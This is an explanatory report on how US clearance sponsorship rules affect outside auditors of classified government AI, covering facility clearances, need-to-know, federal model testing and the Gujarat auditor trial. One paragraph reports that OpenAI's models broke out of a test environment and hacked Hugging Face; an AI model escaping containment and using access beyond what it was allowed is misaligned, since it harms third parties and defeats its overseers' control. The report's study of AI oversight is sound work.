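# Security clearance sponsorship and the independence of outside auditors of classified AI

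## What does an outsider need before seeing a classified AI system?

In the United States, a security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for classified information up to a given level. People cannot apply for their own clearance. A sponsor, which is either a government body or a contractor the government has already cleared, must request it. Organisations need a matching finding, called a facility clearance, which also requires a sponsor. Even with a clearance, a person can see a particular document, dataset or system only if someone with authority over it decides that they need it for government work, a decision known as need-to-know.

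This arrangement causes little trouble when an agency wants the person to have access, as it does with its own staff and suppliers. It is harder for outside auditors, defined here as academic, nonprofit and private evaluators who work for neither the agency that runs an AI system nor the company that built it. Suppose a military service uses AI to find vehicles in drone footage, and a university laboratory wants to measure how often the software confuses a lorry with a missile launcher. If the footage is classified, the laboratory needs a sponsor, and the obvious sponsor is the service it wants to audit. One proposed remedy is independent sponsorship, in which another body would request and maintain the auditor's clearance. The clearance is only one of the decisions involved, so whether independent sponsorship would help depends on which official makes each one.

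### Which parts of an AI system officials may classify

Presidents have set most of the rules by executive order. A 1994 statute, now in the U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information*, directs the President to issue access procedures that bind every executive agency. *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, governs classification itself. It has three levels, and an official chooses among them by the harm a leak could do: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and if there is significant doubt, is supposed to pick the lower level or not classify at all.

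Some information carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* defines sensitive compartmented information as intelligence about sources, methods or analytical processes that people may see only through access systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. A special access programme is a classified programme with its own access list and stricter rules than its level would require, so a researcher who has a Top Secret clearance but is not on the list cannot see it. Only a few officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can create such a programme, and they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access criteria would not protect it.

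The 2009 order has no category for AI. An official who wants to classify part of an AI system has to fit it into one of eight general categories, which include weapons systems and military operations, intelligence sources and methods, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Applying these categories to machine learning takes some inference, but most of what an auditor would ask for fits at least one of them.

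Training data could qualify because the images show how much detail a reconnaissance satellite picks up. It could also qualify as a compilation, since officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so the order would normally not cover the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a commercial model on general sale. It could cover the weights of a copy that a military service has fine-tuned (trained further) on classified images. The uses of a system fall under the order's categories for military operations or intelligence activities.

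An auditor most wants test results, which fit the classification category for vulnerabilities and capabilities almost exactly. For example, a table of error rates by weather, camouflage and vehicle type would show an opponent how to hide from the system.

The same table might also embarrass whoever bought the system. Under the White House order, officials may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But an official of the agency concerned makes the first judgment about whether a weakness is real or just embarrassing. People who already have authorised access can challenge a classification decision and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. An auditor still waiting for a clearance can only request a declassification review, like any other member of the public.

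### The three conditions for access

Section 4.1 of the 2009 order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency head, or someone the head designates, must have found the person eligible. The person must also have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know.

The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which later presidents have amended, sets the standards for eligibility. Bill Clinton's original version grants eligibility to United States citizens after a background investigation and requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a specific project, for compelling reasons, if investigators can cover the person's previous ten years. The order applies to "employees", which it defines to include consultants, contractors, grantees and anyone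 else who acts for or on behalf of an agency, as the agency head determines. This definition excludes someone who examines an agency purely on the public's behalf, so an auditor must work for the government in some formal sense to come within the order.

The 1995 order also requires agencies to keep the number of people eligible for access to the minimum their functions require. Except at agencies where every job requires eligibility, they may request or grant it only for a demonstrated, foreseeable need. They may not request more than the work requires. Under the 2009 order, agencies must establish the need for access before they begin the clearance paperwork, so an auditor cannot get cleared first and then look for a system to examine.

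An outsider's need is assessed in two decisions that are easy to confuse. "Need for access" means that the person's work requires information at a given classification level, such as Secret. Need-to-know applies to particular information, and the 2009 order defines it as an executive-branch determination that the recipient requires that information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". In practice, an authorised holder, someone who already has proper access to the material, makes this decision. The agency where the material originated can mark it so that other agencies must ask before passing it on.

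For contractors, the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define need-to-know more narrowly, tying it to tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". A cleared auditor working under contract can see what the contract calls for, so whoever drafts the contract has a large say in what the auditor sees.

The two kinds of refusal also differ in what a person can do about them. If officials find someone ineligible, the 1995 White House order normally provides for a written explanation as full as security permits, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. If officials decide that someone does not need access, or no longer needs it, that decision is discretionary and "conclusive". An agency that sees no need for an audit can therefore refuse the auditor access without explaining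 why.

### The facility clearance

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, section 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets further requirements for organisations. "Entity eligibility determination" is the regulatory name for the facility clearance. A contractor or prospective contractor cannot apply for its own facility clearance. It needs a sponsor, which must be either a contractor that already holds one or a government contracting activity, meaning a part of an agency with authority to buy things and make agreements. The sponsor may act at any stage of a contract or agreement, including bidding, if the organisation must have classified access to take part in that stage.

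Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), part 2004 of the same title, "agreement" includes memoranda of understanding, projects and other legitimate government requirements, so an unpaid audit could in principle qualify. Section 117.9 also doesn't require the sponsor of a full clearance to be the agency whose information the organisation will see. Another agency could sponsor the clearance if it had its own legitimate requirement for the organisation to have access, and any scheme for independent sponsorship would have to start from that gap in the wording.

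The sponsor can only request a clearance, and the decision belongs to one of five "cognizant security agencies": the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. For military work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, handles the case. So when the audited system belongs to the Army or Navy, the sponsor and DCSA are usually both in the Defense Department, although in different parts of it.

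To qualify, an organisation must exist under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity in its dealings. Three of its officials need clearances: the senior manager, the facility security officer, and the official in charge of detecting insider threats (cleared staff who might misuse their access). DCSA can also require clearances for others with influence over the organisation's management, or agree to formally exclude some of them from classified material.

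The organisation must also pass a check for foreign ownership, control or influence. Under part 2004 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it fails if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it is used, to affect its management in a way that could lead to unauthorised access or harm its classified work. A "foreign interest" can be a government, a company or any individual who is not a United States citizen or national, and the power may come through shares, contracts or a say in choosing the board. The organisation is ineligible until it has agreed remedies with the security agency. These range from a board resolution excluding foreign shareholders from classified matters to a trust that gives their votes to cleared Americans. A nonprofit is more likely to face foreign influence without ownership, for which the remedies include cutting or diversifying foreign income. The law firm Covington's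 *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) notes that a company that leaves such influence unresolved cannot keep an active clearance. The proposed rule would extend similar checks to defence contractors whose work is unclassified.

A facility clearance has no fixed term, but to get and keep one, an organisation must need access for a legitimate government requirement. When that need ends, the security agency ends the clearance after consulting the contracting activities concerned, and the organisation returns or disposes of its classified material as those activities instruct. The reason, as with individual clearances, is that each cleared organisation is one more place from which secrets can escape and one more for the government to inspect. This hardly matters to a company with a steady run of defence contracts, but an auditor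 that examines one system this year and hopes to examine another in three years would probably have to find a sponsor again.

Officials have some discretion over how generously they interpret "need." In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced that it would sponsor startups before they had won any major contract and hold their clearances for more than a year (Vincent 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The startups would show the unit their products or plans and receive a small prototype contract. DCSA would still decide whether to clear each one. The Pentagon evidently can sponsor organisations early and keep them cleared when it wants their technology, but this plan does not cover groups that offer criticism instead.

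### Why universities find the terms hard

The industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) cover educational institutions as well as companies, and also apply to grants and research agreements. But they fit universities badly. A university's senior manager is typically a president who has little interest in holding a clearance, and its trustees are numerous and change often. Many of its AI researchers are foreign graduate students, whom the citizenship rule mostly keeps out. Its gifts, partnerships and overseas campuses are all relevant to the foreign-influence check. The Pentagon has been paying more attention to such ties. In August 2026 it told 30 universities to audit research partners that it had flagged as security threats, according to *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities* (Bennet,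 2026).

Classified contracts also restrict publication. When DCSA inspects a cleared organisation, it checks that the contracting activity approved any public release of information about the classified contract. A university that promises its staff freedom to publish has to make an exception for this work.

*How to become a cleared facility* (2022), from the Association of University Export Control Officers, lists some ways around a full campus clearance. The sponsor could host the work at its own site, though the university would still need a "non-possessing" facility clearance, which lets staff see classified material but not keep it on campus. The sponsor could also clear individual academics through joint appointments. Or the university could set up a separate legal entity, financially and legally independent enough to hold the clearance itself. Hosting and joint appointments are cheaper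 for the university, but they place the auditor in the sponsor's building or on its staff, which is awkward if the sponsor is also being audited.

Agencies can also avoid the contractor system. Section 117.2(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations preserves their authority to grant "any individual designated by them" access to classified information under their control, outside the industrial programme. An agency could therefore bring in a professor as a consultant without clearing the university. The professor would still have to meet the executive orders' requirements on eligibility, nondisclosure and need-to-know. An agency can waive need-to-know for historians, but the order that allows this has no such waiver for auditors. Designating an individual removes a good deal of paperwork, but it also makes access depend more directly on the agency's goodwill, because the agency picks the individual.

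### A worked example

A hypothetical nonprofit with 15 staff, incorporated in Delaware, wants to test a Secret-level target-recognition system that a military service runs on drone footage. Two of its engineers are not American citizens, and a fifth of its income comes from a foundation in London.

1. **What is Secret?** The service has already settled this. An official with responsibility for the programme, or the senior official in charge of classification, has signed a guide that lists what is classified and at what level. The nonprofit may not know whether the error rates are on the list.

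2. **Who will sponsor?** The nonprofit asks the service's contracting activity, which has to want the test and write an agreement that requires Secret access. The company that built the system could sponsor the group instead, as a subcontractor, if it holds a clearance, but then the auditor would depend on the developer. If both decline and no other agency has a requirement for the work, the matter ends here. Section 117.9 contains no procedure for contesting a refusal to sponsor.

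3. **Is the request sound?** DCSA reviews the sponsorship. It rejects about half of the nearly 2,300 it receives in a year, according to DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024).

4. **Can the managers hold clearances?** The nonprofit submits its corporate documents and names people to the three required posts. They have until day 45 to send in their own clearance applications, on the timetable in DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap*. Defense Department adjudicators decide each case.

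5. **Does the London money matter?** The group declares it on a standard form, and DCSA judges whether it amounts to foreign influence. DCSA might accept a board resolution or ask the group to find other donors. If the group refuses, the service can request a limited clearance for this one agreement, but the service would have to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk.

6. **Where will the testing happen?** After an orientation meeting, DCSA issues the facility clearance. It does not allow the group to store anything. To keep weights or footage at its own office, the nonprofit needs a separate DCSA approval of its safeguards, and only if the service's contract specification calls for storage there. Otherwise the testers work on the service's premises, probably on its computers.

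7. **Which staff may take part?** DCSA limits the number to those the contract requires, and Defense Department adjudicators decide whether each is eligible. The two foreign engineers can join only if officials find compelling reasons to grant them limited access. Everyone admitted signs a nondisclosure agreement.

8. **What may they see?** The people in the service who hold the material decide need-to-know item by item. Suppose that the agreement covers accuracy on a stored set of images. The testers then ask for logs from live missions, because they suspect that the system does worse in the field. The programme office can answer that the logs are not essential to the contract. If the logs belong to a special access programme, the testers also need places on its list, under procedures that the head of the agency that created it has laid down.

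9. **What may they publish?** Any part of their report that restates or paraphrases classified information carries the same classification, and the contracting activity gives the guidance on what that covers. It must also approve any public release.

10. **What happens afterwards?** The agreement ends, and the service tells the group what to return. If the group has no other classified work, DCSA terminates the facility clearance. Should the service later retrain the model, the group would need a new agreement before it could test the new version.

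DCSA can stop the audit at several of these points on security grounds, and an independent sponsor would face the same tests. The service decides at the start whether to have an audit and, once the testers are cleared, what they may see and publish. Another sponsor could take over the request in step 2 but would not control the logs in step 8 without a further change in the rules.

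## Who examines classified AI now, and on whose authority?

The federal government already tests AI in classified settings, but most of the testing it has announced is of models that private companies built and plan to sell. In those tests, government scientists check whether a new model could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a power company's network. Auditors of the government's own AI would instead check whether a system that a military service or intelligence agency runs is accurate and lawful. The same model can be involved in both. Government scientists might test a company's model, and a military service might later fine-tune a copy on classified footage. The earlier tests would not measure how often the fine-tuned copy mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher.

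### Government tests of companies' models

The main civilian tester is a small centre inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which agencies pool experts and equipment to test models in areas such as nuclear security, biology, hacking and conventional weapons. The founding members in November 2024 were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.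 By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

That month the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The government's testers get their clearances through their own agencies and need the company only for access to the model. A nonprofit that wants to audit an agency may need that agency for both clearances and access.

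In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) told several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, now makes the most important decision, which is whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The departments must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but NIST does not decide which models are covered.

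The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But the label itself isn't voluntary, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). NSA applies it using a benchmark that the developer may be unable to see or contest, because officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The government also has stronger powers outside the order. Ten days after the President signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models, and lifted the controls at the end of the month.

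Classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this justification in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but criticizes the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The missing summary seems the more serious gap, since GAO has statutory audit powers whether or not an executive order mentions it.

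NSA also wants to use the models it is rating. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. This experience probably makes NSA a better judge of hacking ability. But the agency also has an interest in the outcome of its ratings, because the scheme that identifies a model as dangerous can also give the government early access to it. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model.

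The Commerce centre, which had released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, stopped publishing. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In response, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". By November the centre had still not resumed publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

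The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports this, though it is also second-hand. It relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run the centre six months before, which would have been about April, well before the June order.

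The centre is poorly placed to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention. Officials were able to stop the centre's publications without changing anyone's clearance.

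The White House has also withheld the framework for the voluntary scheme. Officials finished it by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

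On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework and the terms on which companies take part. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Congress has not seen the rules either. It quotes a White House official as saying that although the material was unclassified, this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the benchmarks, but Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for those. A clearance would not have helped the group, because the government was refusing to release an unclassified document.

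AI companies have sometimes given outsiders more access. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Protect Democracy notes that they worked through about 1,300 transcripts and published their own analysis within weeks. The evaluators had no right to this access and needed OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI could grant it without asking anyone to sponsor a clearance.

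### What the rules require for the government's own AI

The main directive on the government's own systems is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by the President on June 5. It requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and operates within the law. The memorandum requires testing but leaves it to the agencies. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

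The memorandum gave the NSA director, acting for the Secretary of Defense, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication. NSA therefore helps write the tests for government systems and also decides which commercial models are "covered".

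The memorandum names no outside examiner. The closest provision is a planned reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" to support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The reserve could eventually supply people who have the skills for audits, and perhaps some who already hold clearances. As written, though, its members would help the government when asked, and the memorandum gives them no authority to choose a system and examine it.

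*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the U.S. Congress' annual defence authorisation act, requires the Defense Department to set up an internal team by June 2026. By June 2027, the team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models that covers performance, documentation, testing procedures, security and ethical principles. The Secretary of Defense must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028.

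A system counts as major only if it affects an important information system, supports military operations or the department's other functions, and has at least 500 users in the department a year. Systems still in research or testing do not count. The user threshold could exclude some of the AI that an outside auditor would most want to see. If 60 analysts use the target-recognition system in the earlier example, this section of the law does not require anyone to assess it, however many strikes depend on its output.

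The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer heads the team. The officer's office, the CDAO, describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In 2025 the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and one of its senior officials said the change was helping it deliver AI more quickly. People whose job is to get AI into use have good reasons to want it to work, and they can fix faults that an outsider could only report, but they are also under pressure to finish on time. The section names the military services' AI, information and acquisition officials as members of the team, but not the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, though the Secretary can add it.

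Section 1533 allows some outside input, because the framework must include procedures for using assessments by other executive agencies. An assessment by the Commerce centre could therefore qualify, but one by a university would need an agency to adopt it. The Secretary must brief the defence committees in Congress on the "status" of the work within 30 days of completing each milestone, but the section does not expressly require the department to hand over the test results.

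The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence community's own chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must cover lawfulness and trustworthiness as well as accuracy, and the section names object recognition as one of the uses. The officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them. A companion provision requires each agency to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI it buys or builds, according to Lawfare.

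The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, has already built its own environment for testing AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. But the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings that Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

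### Who can look inside

Five groups have a regular route to a clearance and some reason to examine the government's AI. None has to find a sponsor the way an unaffiliated nonprofit does.

| Examiner | Who arranges the clearance | Whom the examiner answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | The Defense Department, as employer | The Secretary of Defense, with an annual report to Congress |
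| Inspectors general | Usually the department or agency they inspect | The head of that body, and Congress |
| GAO | GAO, for its own staff | Congress |
| Congressional staff | The House or Senate, with Defense Department adjudicators deciding eligibility | The member or committee that employs them |
| AI companies' cleared employees | The company, once it has a facility clearance | The company, and the agency through its contract |

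The Pentagon test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, does the work closest to an outside auditor's. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops receive them. It could in principle examine the AI inside a drone or a missile as part of the whole weapon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law did not require and to cut its staff, which he estimated would save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

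The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists a total of 45 authorised posts in January 2026. The cyber assessment team is nearly back to its old size, with nine posts compared with ten before the order, but the land warfare group has five, down from 19. The report's table shows no separate AI team. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. Staff told GAO that they had too many programmes to follow, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

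The office has also lost some of its secure workspace, which has hurt its classified work. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on the Pentagon's fast-track route for buying weapons. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its coverage of that route, but in February 2026 its list included just 15 fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In August the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Outsiders are now less likely to learn what the office finds, even when it does examine a system.

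Inspectors general work inside the bodies they investigate, but by law they also report to Congress. In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General set out to evaluate how well the Pentagon's AI office was developing strategy and policy, and how it was acquiring and building AI products. The inspector general found the strategy and policy unfinished, limited the evaluation to them, and published the report with redactions. Starting with the missing policies may well have been sensible, but the evaluation did not assess the products.

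GAO is further from the audited agency, because it belongs to the legislative branch and clears its own staff. It can evidently get substantial access to the Pentagon. For its report on the test office, it obtained staffing data, reviewed internal documents and interviewed officials over six months. It sent the department a draft for comment before giving the report to Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews how federal agencies buy AI. This work on staffing, management and purchasing can help establish whether anyone is checking the AI, but to measure a classified model's error rate GAO would also need the model, suitable test data and people who can run the tests.

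Congressional staff mostly depend on what agencies tell them. The defence act gives them the Section 1533 briefings and, under Section 1061, more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis. They can use this to ask better questions, and agencies have a reason to answer because congressional committees control their budgets. Staff seldom have the time or equipment to test a model. Pentagon adjudicators also decide whether most of these staff are eligible for clearances.

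The AI companies' own cleared employees often know the models best. Their employers request their clearances, as other cleared contractors do for their staff. The June memorandum directs agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, which may include help vetting the companies' personnel. But these employees work for the developer, so they are not outside auditors. If they find a serious fault in a deployed system, they may have to criticise their employer's product in front of its customer.

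The employer may not be able to act on the finding on its own, either. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. It also directs them, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute, which went to court, was about the company's terms, not an engineer's test results, but an engineer at another company might still take it as a warning.

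People from outside government already help with the Pentagon's classified testing through the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The institute runs a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a non-government research organisation tied to its sponsoring agency by a long-term agreement. Its analysts supported the test office under contract and managed a store of test data for it. After Hegseth's 2025 order, the institute received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

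## How can an agency choose its own auditor, and does that change the findings?

The Pentagon could cancel the Institute for Defense Analyses' tasks without finding fault with anyone's clearance, and an agency would have similar control over an outside auditor. It can also quietly choose its auditor by sponsoring one laboratory and never replying to another. The laboratory it picks may be good, but auditors who depend on the audited body for access might still report differently from those who don't. Nobody appears to have tested this on classified systems, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

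### Six approval steps

An approval step is any point at which an official can admit, limit or stop an auditor. The table leaves out security officials' decisions about who is eligible for a clearance. The audited agency usually controls the other approval steps.

| Approval step | What the agency can do without giving a reason | What the auditor can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Decline to request a clearance, or sponsor someone else | Look for another agency with its own need for the work, or a cleared contractor |
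| Contract scope | Limit the audit to certain data, versions or questions | Negotiate, or refuse to sign |
| Need-to-know | Withhold particular records | Ask the contracting activity to confirm that the contract requires them |
| Special access programme | Leave the auditor off the access list | Ask for a place, if the auditor knows the programme exists |
| Renewal | Let the agreement end, and usually the facility clearance with it | Find a new sponsor |
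| Review before publication | Withhold approval, even for unclassified findings | Contest the classification of the underlying information while still cleared |

The agency decides on sponsorship and scope before anyone knows the audit's results, but it considers renewal and publication after it has them.

Limiting the scope is probably the most useful of these powers, because an agency can do it while cooperating fully. Suppose the service in the earlier drone example gives the testers a stored set of images, most of them taken in clear weather. The testers report that the software identifies 96% of the vehicles correctly. The figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how well the software works in fog. The testers have weak grounds for asking for more because they signed the agreement. Tying access to the contract works well enough for ordinary purchasing, where the government knows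 in advance what it wants, but auditors often don't learn which records they need until they see the first odd result.

Auditors can at least complain about records they know exist. But the Pentagon does not publicly acknowledge some special access programmes, so a team could test the standard version of a system and never learn that such a programme runs a modified copy.

Review before publication is clearly justified when the findings would help an enemy. But the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also require a contractor to get approval before publishing unclassified information about a classified contract. People given access to sensitive compartmented information sign a further, lasting agreement to submit anything they write about it for review, and the agency is supposed to respond within 30 working days.

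An auditor who suspects that an agency classified a finding to avoid embarrassment may be unable to challenge it directly. The 2009 executive order's challenge procedure excludes documents that must be submitted for review under a nondisclosure agreement. The auditor would therefore have to challenge the marking on the test data itself, and do so before losing access to it. Partial release is even harder to answer. If the agency publishes the average accuracy but keeps the breakdown by weather classified, the auditor cannot publicly explain why the average is misleading.

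### Refusal, friction and self-restraint

An agency can refuse an auditor in one step, by declining to sponsor it. If no one will sponsor the auditor, generous terms on publication make no difference. But a refusal is a specific decision, so a senator or a reporter can ask why the agency turned down a qualified laboratory.

Small delays add up across the steps. If each of the six took five weeks longer than necessary, the audit would finish 30 weeks late, even though no single official had done anything unusual. Lateness matters more for AI than for most equipment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model and the software around it. A service that retrains its model every few months could receive a report on a version it no longer uses. Deliberate delay is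 also hard to prove, because an understaffed security office and a hostile programme office look much the same from outside.

Self-restraint requires no action by the agency. An auditor who hopes for another invitation may ask for fewer logs, choose questions whose answers will pass review, or describe a failure as a limitation. The pressure is probably strongest on an organisation that has hired cleared staff and has only one or two agencies to work for. It should be weaker if the auditor has other income, or a reputation among researchers that depends on finding faults. Outsiders can rarely measure self-restraint, because they would need to know what the auditor would have written otherwise. A trial in India came close to measuring it.

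### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured pollution at the plant three times a year, then sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper, including a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same plant and a power for the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

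Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $500) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost the auditor around 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
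2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits that typically took place within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

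Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and had put 73% of them just below it. The engineers found 59% of readings above the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Under the new rules, such false readings were about 80% less common, or roughly one reading in 20.

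In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets and found that the firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen it. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors taking the new jobs.

The plants then cut their average pollution somewhat, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator permanently reformed the system in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. The new guidelines require random assignment and checks on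 the auditors' accuracy, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. Random assignment without a fair fee, for example, would still leave auditors with a reason to skip measurements. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at the affected plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests the pay itself mattered, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. A reform that changed only who picks the auditor might achieve much less than the whole package did.

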